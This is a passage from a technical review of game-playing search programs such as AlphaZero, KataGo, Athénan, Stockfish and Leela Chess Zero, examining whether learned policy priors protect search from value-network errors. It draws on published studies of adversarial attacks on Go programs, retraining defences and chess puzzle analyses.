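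A program trained with a uniform prior from the start would play into more of those positions and could correct some of its value network's errors. Experiments that replace the prior only after training therefore probably overstate how much a search needs the prior's protection. A better test would train programs with and without a learned prior, have each play with and without one, and count how often each combination chose a move because its value network overrated it. Programs that learn by self-play with only a value network provide part of that comparison.

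## Game programs that search without a learned prior

Several programs play well while choosing moves by estimated value alone, so a search does not always need a learned prior to avoid exploiting its value network. The prior may still matter in AlphaZero, whose value network learns from different data.

### Value iteration without a policy or tree search

Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, trained a value network by a method they call AVI. In each position the program evaluates the result of every legal move once, and the best of these values becomes the training target:

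y(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) − γ · V(f(s, a))]

Here f(s, a) is the position after move a, R is the result if that move ends the game, γ is a discount factor, and V is the network's estimate for the player to move. The minus sign is there because the player to move after a is the opponent. During training the program usually plays the highest-valued move, but in the two main games it plays a random one 30% of the time. After training it always plays the highest-valued move. It uses no policy at either stage and never looks more than one move ahead.

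This design is among the most vulnerable to search exploiting its own value network, because the program considers every move, plays the one the network rates highest, and trains on that same rating.

Boige and colleagues compared AVI with versions of their own AlphaZero that used between 32 and 512 simulations per move. They tested on Connect Four and 7×7 Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board. Both games have exact solvers, so the team could check values and moves against perfect play. AVI's value estimates were more accurate than those of every AlphaZero version in both games, and all 20 of its training runs in each game were stable. Its moves were better than every AlphaZero version's in Hex and close to the best version's in Connect Four. In matches against the 512-simulation version, AVI took about 45% of the points in Connect Four and 69% in Hex. It evaluated at most 7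 positions per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex.

The comparison of values is slightly unfair to AlphaZero because its network learns to predict the results of its own games, which include randomly sampled moves, whereas the solvers assume perfect play. The comparison of moves avoids this problem and is directly relevant to evaluator exploitation, since a program that looks one move ahead can prefer a losing move to a winning one only if its value network ranks them wrongly. The test positions came from random play, so AVI's network was fairly reliable even on unusual positions, although its training games also contained many random moves.

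In Connect Four, the team also ran a minimax search that used AlphaZero's value network without its prior, and it played better as it looked further ahead. The same search with AVI's network was much stronger. Replacing AlphaZero's value network with AVI's also improved AlphaZero's ordinary search, with the prior unchanged. Boige and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero relies on its prior partly to make up for less accurate values. However, Connect Four has at most seven legal moves per turn, so a search has few chances to find an overrated move.

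On Othello and 9×9 Go, AVI lost to MiniZero, a published AlphaZero-style program that used 200 simulations per move. The losses are more likely due to AVI looking only one move ahead than to a poor value network, because MiniZero became stronger when it used AVI's value network with its own prior. The team did not try a deeper search without a prior on these two games, and they tested neither chess nor full-sized Go.

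### Minimax programs that learn only values

Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2020), in *Minimax Strikes Back*, tested deeper searches without a policy. Their program repeatedly extends the line of play that currently looks best for both sides, evaluates every legal move at its end, and passes the values up by minimax. For training they used Descent, a variant that follows each line to the end of the game (from *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge*, 2020).

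Cohen-Solal and Cazenave played the minimax program against Polygames, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. When both trained on one graphics processor, the minimax program won all 400 games of Othello and all 400 of Breakthrough, a game in which two sides race their pawns across the board. The minimax program had trained for one day and Polygames for six. They then played it against Polygames networks that had trained on 100 to 300 processors and come first or second in a 2020 tournament. The table gives the minimax program's wins in 600 games.

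| Thinking time per move | Breakthrough | Othello 8×8 | Othello 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 66% | 97% | 98% |
| 5 seconds | 46% | 94% | 79% |
| 15 seconds | 35% | 71% | 71% |

The minimax program's advantage shrank as thinking time increased. The longer search without a prior may have found more overrated positions, or Polygames may have made better use of the extra time.

Another of their experiments helps separate these explanations. They took 13 Polygames networks trained for Hex, replaced PUCT with UCT, which ignores the policy prior, and varied the exploration constant c. The search with c = 0 beat the one with c = 1 in 73% of games at 94 visits per move, 69% at 640 and 65% at 1,600. Exploring with c = 1 therefore did the most harm in short searches, as we would expect if it spread visits too thinly. Harm from value errors should have persisted or grown as visits increased.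 But neither search used a prior, so the experiment does not measure what the prior would have added.

The minimax program became Athénan. Cohen-Solal reports in *Completeness of Unbounded Best-First Minimax and Descent Minimax* (2026) that it has won 57 gold medals at the Computer Olympiad, an annual contest for game programs, and holds the title in 20 games. He also claims that it learns at least thirty times faster than AlphaZero. These are a developer's claims about his own program, but its Olympiad wins include some against AlphaZero-style entrants.

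Such a search still needs a good value network. *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025) points out that with a bad evaluator, best-first minimax plays worse than ordinary minimax, because the evaluator determines which positions to search as well as their values. Athénan's success is therefore evidence that self-play can produce a good enough evaluator, but it is little evidence of how the same search would perform with a poor one.

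### Stockfish

Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, has no learned policy prior. It uses alpha-beta search, a form of minimax that skips lines that cannot change the result, and since 2020 a small neural network has helped it evaluate positions. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, compared Stockfish 13's raw evaluations with the results of deep searches. They found that the evaluations of winning and losing positions overlapped considerably, especially in positions from strong play.

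Hand-written rules also narrow Stockfish's search. The 2016 version that Silver and colleagues describe used them to skip some moves and search unpromising ones less deeply. Before evaluating a position, the engine also played out pending captures and checks, because its evaluation was unreliable until they were settled. It examined about 70 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 80,000, so it could check many more refutations. Stockfish therefore plays strongly without a learned prior, but its search is still highly selective.

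### Exact rules and final results

All these programs compute the effect of each move exactly and score finished games by the rules, so a line that reaches the end of the game has no value error to exploit. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, tested a game in which deeper minimax search led to worse moves. The problem disappeared when the evaluator recognised wins at various levels of the tree instead of only at the bottom.

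Cohen-Solal measured how much a search program gains from marking the positions whose result it has proved, to distinguish them from positions it has only estimated. Over 22 games, with about 2,700 matches in each, the program with these marks averaged 0.063 against the same program without them, on a scale from −1 to 1. The gain was 0.55 in Ataxx and 0.28 in ordinary Othello, but close to zero in chess, Hex and 9×9 Go. Both versions scored finished games exactly, so the experiment understates the full benefit of exact results.

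AlphaZero's search also uses the exact rules and results of the game. Near the end of a game, these are a strong alternative to the policy prior as an explanation for why the search resists exploiting its value network. They are a weak explanation in the opening, where few lines reach a result. MuZero has no exact rules inside its search tree, which may be one reason it did so badly with a uniform prior.

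### The opponent's reply

In a two-player game, one good reply is enough to refute an overrated move. If the value network correctly evaluates the position after that reply, minimax discards the overestimate when it searches one move further. AVI does not look at replies when it plays, but its training targets include them, so its network can learn the refutation. A reply offers no protection if the network also overrates every position that follows.

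Single-player tasks have no such check, which may help explain why Hamrick and colleagues' breadth-first search collapsed on Sokoban and Atari games while value-only programs succeed at board games.

Boige and colleagues suggest a related reason for AVI's stability, though they did not test it. Suppose that picking the highest of several noisy estimates adds 0.05 to the estimated value at each step back from the end of a game. In a single-player task without discounting, the overestimate grows from 0.05 to 0.10 to 0.15 and so on. When two players take turns, each step also subtracts the opponent's overestimate, so the total alternates between 0.05 and 0.

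AlphaZero's search can also find refutations, but the earlier calculations showed that a low prior delays them. The prior therefore weakens this protection, but it also keeps the search away from many of the moves that need refuting.

### Averaging and choosing by visits

Averaging cannot explain the success of AVI or Athénan, since both back up the best value instead of an average. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave found minimax stronger than averaging when both used the same value networks and no prior. In 10×10 Othello, the minimax program won 98% of its games against the tournament network, while the best averaging version won 37%. Some of that gap came from evaluating positions in batches, which only the minimax version did. Without batching, minimax did 5 to 9 points better against an older champion Hex program than the best averaging version did.

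Averaging can also mislead a search whose evaluator is perfect. Nguyen and Ramanujan built synthetic games in which they controlled the critical rate, the chance that an alternative to the correct move throws away a win. When every alternative threw away the win, UCT chose worse moves as its search budget grew, whatever its other settings. When only half did, the problem almost disappeared. They prove that with enough forced exploration the problem occurs even with a perfect evaluator, because the average includes many replies that a competent opponent would not play. In their chess samples, the critical rate was above 0.9 in 40% to 50% of positions.

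A learned prior would reduce this problem by giving bad replies fewer visits, which brings the average closer to the minimax value. An AlphaZero-style search could therefore lose strength under a uniform prior even if its value network made no errors. Alpha-beta search also had trouble with the same synthetic games, but this mostly doesn't happen in real games because neighbouring positions tend to have similar values.

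Playing the most visited move may explain protection against value-network errors better than averaging does. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave's program plays the move its search has selected most often, so a sudden late rise in one move's estimated value cannot decide which move it plays. When they kept the same search but played the move with the highest value, wins fell from 98% to 71% in 10×10 Othello and from 97% to 90% in 8×8 Othello. Results in Breakthrough hardly changed, and with one Hex network the highest-value rule did better. AlphaZero also plays the most visited move in matches, so this rule could explain protection that might otherwise be credited to the prior.

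### Training on the positions the search reaches

Descent trains its value network on every position in the search tree, including those that never occur in the game. If the search overrates a move and then finds the refutation, the corrected value becomes a training target even if the program doesn't play that move. AVI trains only on positions from its games, but it often plays random moves, so those positions are varied.

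AlphaZero has a weaker version of this protection because it trains only on positions from its games, and its prior keeps many overrated moves out of those games. The prior therefore helps preserve the value network's errors even as it steers the search away from them, so AlphaZero may need its prior more than Athénan would.

### Convergence on the true value

There is a more general argument that the prior is unimportant. Given enough time, tree search expands the whole game tree and replaces every estimate with a real result, so errors in the value network eventually stop affecting which move it chooses. On this view, the network only saves time by storing the results of earlier searches. The prior would not matter in the end either, because it only delays the search of some moves.

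The mathematical support for this is weaker than it may sound. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) argues that the original convergence proof for UCT relied on a condition that is unlikely to hold in general. A corrected version does converge, but *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation* (Chang, 2024) reports that its expected error shrinks only as 1/√n, where n is the number of simulations. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes about a hundred times as many simulations. In synthetic games, *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) reports that UCT's convergence time grew roughly exponentially with the depth of the winning strategy.

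Best-first minimax may never converge unless it marks proved positions. Cohen-Solal explains that it can keep returning to a finished line because the exact result looks better than the estimate for an unfinished alternative, even if that alternative is really the best move. He proves that with the marks, the search solves any finite game in finite time. Orseau and Munos note that their enormous lower bounds for the worst case described earlier do not apply to a search that never revisits a finished game.

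Practical search budgets are far from the limit. A search of five million positions could cover every line of four moves in chess (two by each side), but not every line of five. AlphaZero searches much further along a few lines, but in the middle of a game nearly all the values it backs up are network estimates. Even at ten million visits per move, KataGo has lost to adversarial attacks.

Training brings the limit somewhat closer, but only for positions that occur in the games or resemble those that do. In other positions, a longer search can find an overrated move and then continue for millions of visits without reaching the result that would expose the error.

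## Attacks on Go programs that search

A policy prior can keep a program's own search close to the kind of play seen in training, but it does not restrict the opponent, who can make the game unfamiliar, as in adversarial attacks on Go programs. The prior also matters in these attacks because an AlphaZero-style search uses it to decide which of the opponent's replies to examine.

### The cyclic attack

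In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary program to beat a fixed version of KataGo. The adversary learned much as AlphaZero does, except that it played every training game against KataGo and its search used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's moves. It could query KataGo's network but had no access to the network's weights.

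The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing while behind on points, which ended the game. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and a second adversary found the cyclic attack. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling its liberties, the empty points next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to surround a small group with a ring of stones, then gradually surrounds and captures the ring. Such rings are rare in ordinary games.

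| KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | On | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | On | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Off | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Off | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Off | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures are imprecise. With 50 games, the 95% interval around 72% runs from about 58% to 83%, so the drop from 82% could be due to chance. The longest searches also ran on 1,024 parallel threads, which tends to weaken play at a given number of visits. Even so, Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is stronger than any human player with more than about 128 visits per move. The adversary used only 600 visits per move and loses to human amateurs, so it does not beat KataGo by playing good Go.

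KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, and this prediction often collapsed only one move before the capture. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo can still confidently predict a win many moves after its position has become hopeless.

### The opponent takes the game out of trained play

If the prior protects a search by steering it towards positions that the value network judges accurately, that protection depends on the program controlling where the game goes. In the cyclic attack, the adversary makes half the moves, so KataGo can follow its prior closely and still reach a position that its value network badly misjudges.

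The overrated moves in these games are also ordinary ones. KataGo plays elsewhere on the board while its ring of stones is in danger, and its policy network gives those moves high priors. A low prior can delay the choice of a strange sacrifice, but it doesn't help when the mistake is a normal-looking move.

The attack relies on KataGo staying close to its policy. The adversary's search assumes that KataGo plays directly from its policy network without searching. KataGo was actually searching with 4,096 visits per move, but the adversary still won over 95% of the games. Simulating KataGo's search as well as its policy did not improve the attack against searches of up to 128 visits, the most that Wang and colleagues tested in this comparison.

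A policy can also protect a program by accident. An early and much weaker KataGo network, playing without search, resisted the later versions of the adversary better than the strong networks did. A Go expert on the team examined the games and found little sign that the early network detected the traps. It played more defensive moves when it was far ahead, and some of them happened to save the threatened group.

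### The prior as a model of the opponent

PUCT needs a policy prior for both players' moves, and KataGo uses the same network for both. At the opponent's turns, it applies the same PUCT formula with the values reversed. In self-play, KataGo's policy is a good model of the opponent because the opponent is the same program. Against anyone else, a reply to which KataGo's policy assigns a low probability gets few visits, even if the actual opponent is certain to play it. The prior can therefore make the search miss a threat as well as the refutation of a blunder.

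In its search, the adversary uses KataGo's policy for KataGo's moves and its own policy for its own moves, while KataGo searches as if it were playing itself. This difference may be one reason why the adversary can win with a tiny fraction of KataGo's visits, and why Wang and colleagues found that giving the adversary more than 600 visits did not help.

The delay compounds when a threat takes several moves to carry out. Wang and colleagues sampled 25 games that KataGo lost at ten million visits per move. KataGo's last chance to win came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture of the ring, so the adversary needed about four moves of its own. Suppose the value network doesn't detect the danger until the capture and so rates every reply equally. PUCT then visits replies roughly in proportion to their priors. If each of the adversary's moves has prior P and KataGo's moves in between make no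 difference, the search needs about 1/P⁴ visits to play the threat out once.

| Prior of each of the four moves | Visits before the search first reaches the capture |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 |
| 0.03 | 1.2 million |
| 0.01 | 100 million |
| 0.004 (uniform prior, 250 legal moves) | 3.9 billion |

These figures are rough. They leave out the first-play deduction, which would lengthen the wait, and ignore that the adversary can often surround a ring in more than one way, which would shorten it. But they show that a search of ten million visits could easily miss a four-move threat if the policy gives each move 1%.

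The last row limits the case against the learned prior. Go has so many legal replies that a search with a uniform prior would take even longer to find this threat. Compared with a uniform prior, the learned prior helps the search find the threat if it gives the necessary moves more than about 0.4% each, and hides the threat if it gives them less.

Wang and colleagues did not report the priors of the moves that surround and capture the ring, nor did they test KataGo with a uniform prior. Those priors may be low, because if KataGo evaluates rings as safe, neither side in its self-play games has much reason to attack one, and the policy network learns to give such attacks low probability. Wang and colleagues measured the win rates and KataGo's mistaken confidence, but the explanation that low priors keep the search from finding the threat is inferred from the formula.

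### Whether the policy or the value network failed

KataGo's policy and value networks both failed. Without search, KataGo chooses its moves from the policy network alone, and it lost all 1,048 games it played this way. The policy network therefore plays into the trap and does not reliably get out of it.

Wang and colleagues tested many versions of KataGo's value network on pairs of almost identical boards. They changed one or two stones so that a ring was complete on one board and broken on the other. The change had almost no effect on the score, and none on which groups could survive or what the best next moves were. Many versions of the network still evaluated the two boards very differently. The test involved no search, so neither the policy prior nor PUCT could have caused the difference.

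Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested a mechanism to Wang and colleagues. The network may pass information about liberties from stone to stone along a group. If the group forms a ring, the information can travel back to its starting point without the network detecting this. The network would then count the same liberties several times and evaluate the group as very safe.

Measurements inside the network are compatible with this but don't confirm it. Completing or breaking a ring strongly changed a few of the 256 channels (sets of values, one for each point on the board) in one of the later layers. Retraining KataGo on ring positions changed the same channels. KataGo's policy and value outputs share these layers, so a single error in them could make both outputs wrong.

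Errors shared by the policy and value networks are a serious problem for the idea that the prior is a safeguard. The prior protects the search from a value error only if it gives low probability to the moves that lead to that error. If the same misreading causes the value network to rate a ring of stones as safe and the policy network to give low probability to moves that defend it, the prior directs the search towards the error.

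In some positions, KataGo's value network and search corrected its policy. The adversary lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo at a million visits. In five of those losses, it had a winning position but made a mistake that let the ring escape. When Wang and colleagues had the adversary simulate KataGo's search as well as its policy, the adversary found the winning move in all five. Ten simulated visits were enough in two positions, while one needed 100,000. KataGo's search had probably found a defence that its raw policy would have neglected, and the adversary had not allowed for that.

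### What more search can repair

The first attack, which tricked KataGo into passing, shows that a little search can correct a large error when the refutation is short. Without search, KataGo lost 99.9% of games to the adversary, even though its value network put its chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move. When KataGo searched with eight visits, the adversary won 15% of games, while a version that simulated KataGo's search won 88%. Neither version could exploit KataGo at 32 visits or more.

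If KataGo passes and the opponent passes in reply, the game ends and the search scores it by the rules, so the value network's error disappears after two moves. The policy presumably gives a pass a fairly high prior as a reply to a pass, so the search soon tries it. In the cyclic attack, both the capture and the exact result are much further away.

Wang and colleagues tested how much search KataGo needs to defend against the cyclic attack. Their Go expert took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and identified the last position in each that it could still have won. The team then searched those positions for longer.

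| Visits | Positions where KataGo preferred a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

These games came from an earlier adversary that had trained against searches of at most 256 visits. The final adversary set deeper traps. In five positions from games it had won when KataGo searched a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

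A low prior at the root is unlikely to explain those five failures. Under the earlier assumptions about first visits, with a constant c, a billion visits are enough to try any root move whose prior is above about five in a million. But trying the saving move does not help unless the search also finds that the alternatives lose. To find that, the search must either follow a sequence of replies, which low priors may prevent, or get a correct evaluation along the way, which the value network does not provide. The experiment does not separate these two causes.

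Win rates alone overstate how much search protects KataGo. The longer KataGo searches, the more its moves differ from those its policy network would choose, so the adversary predicts them less accurately. An older version of the adversary won less often as KataGo searched more, but won every game in the same test when it simulated KataGo's search exactly. A program may also win more with a longer search because it builds fewer rings. The tests on fixed positions avoid both problems and confirm that search helps.

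The adversary can adapt to longer searches too. It took about 300 million further training steps after first beating KataGo without search to beat it reliably at 4,096 visits. From there, as CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023) recounts, it needed only small amounts of extra data to beat longer searches. (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.)

### Attacks on other programs and on retrained networks

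Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues at DeepMind had already developed an attack similar to the one on KataGo in *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), and used it against a version of AlphaZero that they trained themselves. They held AlphaZero fixed, so a single learner had to find the best response to one known player. In both attacks, the attacker's search sampled the opponent's moves from the opponent's own policy prior. Wang and colleagues report that, in a later version of the paper, the attack won 90% of Go games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits. They estimate that with 800 visits this AlphaZero was between a top-300 professional and slightly superhuman.

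The cyclic attack also works against programs other than KataGo. Without further training, Wang and colleagues' adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs with their own networks. The team's Go expert learned the method from the adversary's games and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits without a computer's help. Since the attack works against different networks and a human can carry it out, the weakness is unlikely to depend on a few unusual priors in KataGo.

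Since December 2022, KataGo's developer has started a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against the retrained KataGo at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The first was KataGo's own continuing training on ring positions. For the second, they alternately retrained an adversary and a KataGo network against each other for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

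| Defence | Best adversary's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The defences cannot be ranked from these figures, because the adversaries and the amounts of training differed. The vision transformer was also weaker than KataGo and had no special training against the attack. But its failure makes it unlikely that convolution alone causes the problem. This is relevant to Wu's suggestion about information passing from stone to stone.

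Retraining worked well against attacks the networks had seen in training. In the nine-round experiment, each new network, when using at least 16 visits, usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones. Retraining did not protect against new variants of the ring, which human players find no harder to defend against than the old ones.

Some of the new attacks became less effective as KataGo searched more. One adversary won 81% of games against the ninth-round network at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The "gift" attack, which beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits, also became much less effective with more search. In this attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then cannot recapture, because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position. In one such game on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*,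 KataGo's estimated chance of winning had reached 98% by move 24. Perhaps the search finds the moves that punish these mistakes sooner than it finds the capture of a well-prepared ring, but Tseng and colleagues' win rates do not establish this.

None of the three defences changed PUCT or how the search uses the prior, so the remaining wins do not measure the prior's contribution. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because an opponent with the same strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. This would affect both the policy and value networks, because they learn from the same games.

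### A card game with hidden information

A recent experiment outside Go also found that search reduces exploitation without eliminating it. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) studied Legends of Code and Magic, a card game in which players cannot see each other's hands. The game's champion program, ByteRL, plays from a policy network without searching. Rubin's program evaluates plans for a whole turn by sampling possible hands and decks for the opponent, playing out one reply turn in each sample, and scoring the results with a value network. It plays the plan with the highest average score.

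Rubin's program and ByteRL were almost equal in ordinary play. Under the competition's time limit, Rubin's program won 51.35% of 10,000 games against ByteRL, while its network without search won only 26.8%. Rubin then trained a separate attacker against each of three frozen opponents.

| Opponent under attack | Attacker's wins after training |
|---|---|
| ByteRL, no search | 90.1% |
| Rubin's search, 16 sampled hands and decks | 61.9% |
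| Rubin's search, 64 sampled hands and decks | 69.3% |

The searching programs were much harder to exploit than ByteRL, even though all three are close in strength. Their search does not use PUCT's visit bonus, so the difference cannot come from a prior that concentrates visits, as it might in AlphaZero. The larger search was not safer than the smaller one, but Rubin trained only one attacker against each, so the gap may be due to chance.

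The result is weaker evidence for search itself than the table suggests. The two searching programs knew which cards were in the opponent's deck, and they used a different kind of network from ByteRL's. Rubin did not attack that network with search turned off, so some of the resistance may come from the network or the extra information.

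## Good moves missed because their prior is low

A low policy prior makes the search slower to explore good moves as well as overrated ones. Chess puzzles are a convenient way to measure this delay, because the right answer is known and is often the kind of move that is usually bad in ordinary games.

### Puzzles that a chess network solves and then gets wrong

Sandmann and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to see which moves a 15-layer Leela Chess Zero network favoured at each stage of its calculation. They cancelled the contributions of all layers after a given one and passed the result through the network's own policy head, which turned it into probabilities for the legal moves. Without search, the resulting policies played better the later the layer, from about 1,000 Elo in the middle of the network to 1,670 at the second-to-last layer and 2,268 at the output.

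In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at an earlier layer of the network but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles and collected 8,648 of them. They kept only puzzles in which the network gave each later winning move a probability above 50% once the first had been played, so the network could continue the combination but did not start it.

In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. Almost half of the winning lines end in checkmate.

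An earlier layer might have found the right move by luck, so the team tested whether the network had calculated the continuation. One attention connection carries information from the square of the player's second move in the winning line back to the square of the first. When the team cut it, the solution was no longer the top move in the second-to-last layer's policy in 29.9% of the puzzles where the test applied. Cutting the other 4,095 connections in the same attention head had this effect in only 9.8%. So in at least a good share of cases, the network had looked ahead and a later step overrode the result. That step was usually the last one, since 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles were still solved just before it.

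Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. Using hand-written evaluation terms from an old version of Stockfish, they found that the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the king and reduce the opponent's threats. They then shifted the activations at the second-to-last layer to give less weight to reducing threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, even though they had chosen the size and location of the shift on a different set. Shifts in random directions helped much less.

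On the other set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the same shift let the network solve 519 more puzzles but made it fail 129 that it had solved before. The reported recovery rates imply that only about 450 of the 10,000 were forgotten puzzles, or roughly two in five of the network's failures. In most of the other failures, no layer had found the solution.

A preference for safety may still be right on average. Puzzle collections contain sacrifices that work and leave out the far larger number that lose, so a change that makes a network more willing to sacrifice will look good on puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues did not report how the altered network performs in whole games.

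### What the value head adds

In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value head rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move the policy chose, so comparing the two moves by value alone would have picked the winning one. These cases are the reverse of evaluator exploitation, because the policy kept the program from playing a move that the value head had correctly rated higher.

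Before the winning move, however, the value head was wrong about the position in much the same way as the policy head. Its average prediction was a 21.6% chance of winning, 42.1% of drawing and 36.3% of losing. After the winning move, the average chance of winning rose to 75.6%. A search gets this better evaluation as soon as it visits the move.

The 97.0% figure compares only two moves. In a few of these positions, the value head might have given a third move a higher value, and a program that chose moves by the value head alone would have played it. The figure also comes from positions chosen because they contain a win, so it doesn't measure how often the value head would judge a sacrifice correctly in an ordinary game. Anyone designing a program would need to know that rate before relying on the value head.

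### How much search recovers

Sandmann and colleagues then ran the full engine with its default match settings, comparing the normal policy prior with one taken from the second-to-last layer. The two programs used the same value head and differed only in the prior, so this is close to the test that most studies of the prior lack. The table shows how often each program played the first move of the solution.

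| Search budget | Forgotten puzzles, normal prior | Forgotten puzzles, earlier layer's prior | Solved puzzles, earlier layer's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.99% |

The "solved" puzzles are the 23,601 puzzles that the normal policy gets right without search, and the engine's accuracy on them stayed at 99.98% or above with its own prior. On the forgotten puzzles, a better prior raised accuracy by more than 20 percentage points at 8 visits but by less than one at 800. The comparison also favours the earlier layer, because the team selected the forgotten puzzles from those the final layer gets wrong.

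Search recovers so much because the priors were not very low. The median prior of the winning move was 15.9%, high enough for search to try the move within its first ten or so visits. In most forgotten puzzles the policy only narrowly missed the winning move, so these puzzles show the problem in its mildest form. They include hardly any winning moves with priors of 1% or 0.1%, which by the visit arithmetic would be delayed by hundreds or thousands of visits.

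The same figures show that the prior is a limited safeguard. If the value head rated a blunder with a prior of 16% as highly as these solutions, the search would visit it just as quickly. At 800 visits, the engine would therefore usually play the blunder unless the search found the refutation.

A few puzzles remained unsolved for another reason. The team also ran the search that Leela uses to produce training targets, which stopped after a median of 861 visits. It gave the winning move the most visits in 99.4% of forgotten puzzles and missed it in 49. In most of those 49, the search tried the winning move but abandoned it because the value head rated the resulting position as lost, so a wider search would not have helped.

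Because the training search succeeded, Leela's training would also have corrected the policy if these positions had come up in self-play. On average, the solution received 93.1% of the visits, which would have been its share of the policy's target. Sandmann and colleagues think that the positions most likely never occurred, and that the policy therefore applied a habit that is sensible in the games it did learn from.

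### When the policy is right and the value network is wrong

In small games the disagreement can be in the opposite direction. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero on noughts and crosses, a 4×4 version of it, and Connect Four in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*. The ordinary 3×3 game is small enough to check the network against perfect play in every legal position.

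AlphaZero soon played the 3×3 game perfectly, but its value network was badly wrong in many positions. In some, it confidently predicted a loss where the player to move could force a win. The errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never visited, which supports the idea that a value network is less reliable away from the play it was trained on. In many of these positions, the policy network still chose the winning move, so a policy can stay accurate where the value network doesn't.

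These examples do not show that the search would have gone wrong without its prior. The reported errors are in the value of the position before the winning move, but a search choosing between moves relies on the values of the positions after them. Leela's value head was also wrong before the winning move and mostly right after it. Grupen and colleagues argue that search masks such faults, since AlphaZero can play perfectly even when its policy and value networks contradict each other.

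They converted the value of the position after each move into a probability proportional to exp(value), then measured the contradiction as the KL divergence of the policy from those probabilities. This measure is hard to interpret on its own. If seven moves are equally good and the policy always picks the same one, the divergence is ln 7, or about 1.95, even though neither network has made a mistake.

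Their remedy changes training in two ways. During training games, the program sometimes chooses its move from the value-based probabilities instead of from the search, so errors in the value network affect play and produce results that can correct them. For each position, the program also trains on whichever rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copy has the value estimate that differs most from the original's. Together these changes reduced the measured contradiction by up to 76% and the average value error by up to 55%. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), a longer account of the same work, reports that the change in move selection alone cut the contradiction by more than half. The reduction in value error is more informative because it does not depend on the ambiguous measure of contradiction.

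Disagreement between the policy and value networks is a sign that one of them is wrong, but it doesn't show which. Following the value head would have helped in Leela's forgotten puzzles, while the policy was the better guide in Grupen and colleagues' examples. PUCT treats the two cases alike, and only further search can show which network is right.

### When the environment changes after training

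A policy prior can also become wrong when the task changes. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) tested this in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*. Their agents learned to cross an 8×8 maze with two walls, one with a gap on the left and the other with a gap on the right. The researchers then moved the gaps without retraining the networks. The search used the altered maze, so only the policy and value networks were out of date.

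When both gaps changed sides, standard PUCT search did badly even with fairly large budgets. Replacing PUCT with UCT, which ignores the prior, helped in some mazes where only one gap had moved, but the results were still far from optimal.

Removing the misleading prior was not enough because the value network still gave high values to the squares beside the old gap. An agent that walks into the new wall stays where it is without penalty, so the estimate falls only through discounting, by 5% per step. After ten attempts, it is still about 60% of its initial value, which may be higher than the estimate for any square on the longer route around the wall.

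Tamassia and Böhmer made three changes to the search:

- They set the exploration constant to zero, so that the search follows its value estimates and the prior has no influence.
- They kept the relevant part of the search tree after each move instead of starting again, so that the tree grew deeper.
- They removed any branch that returned to a square already visited on the same path.

The combined program found nearly optimal routes in every altered maze, even with small budgets. Blocking repeated squares mattered most. Without it, returns in the two fully reversed mazes fell close to zero at every budget tested, and in one of them a 512-node search still used its nodes at the closed wall.

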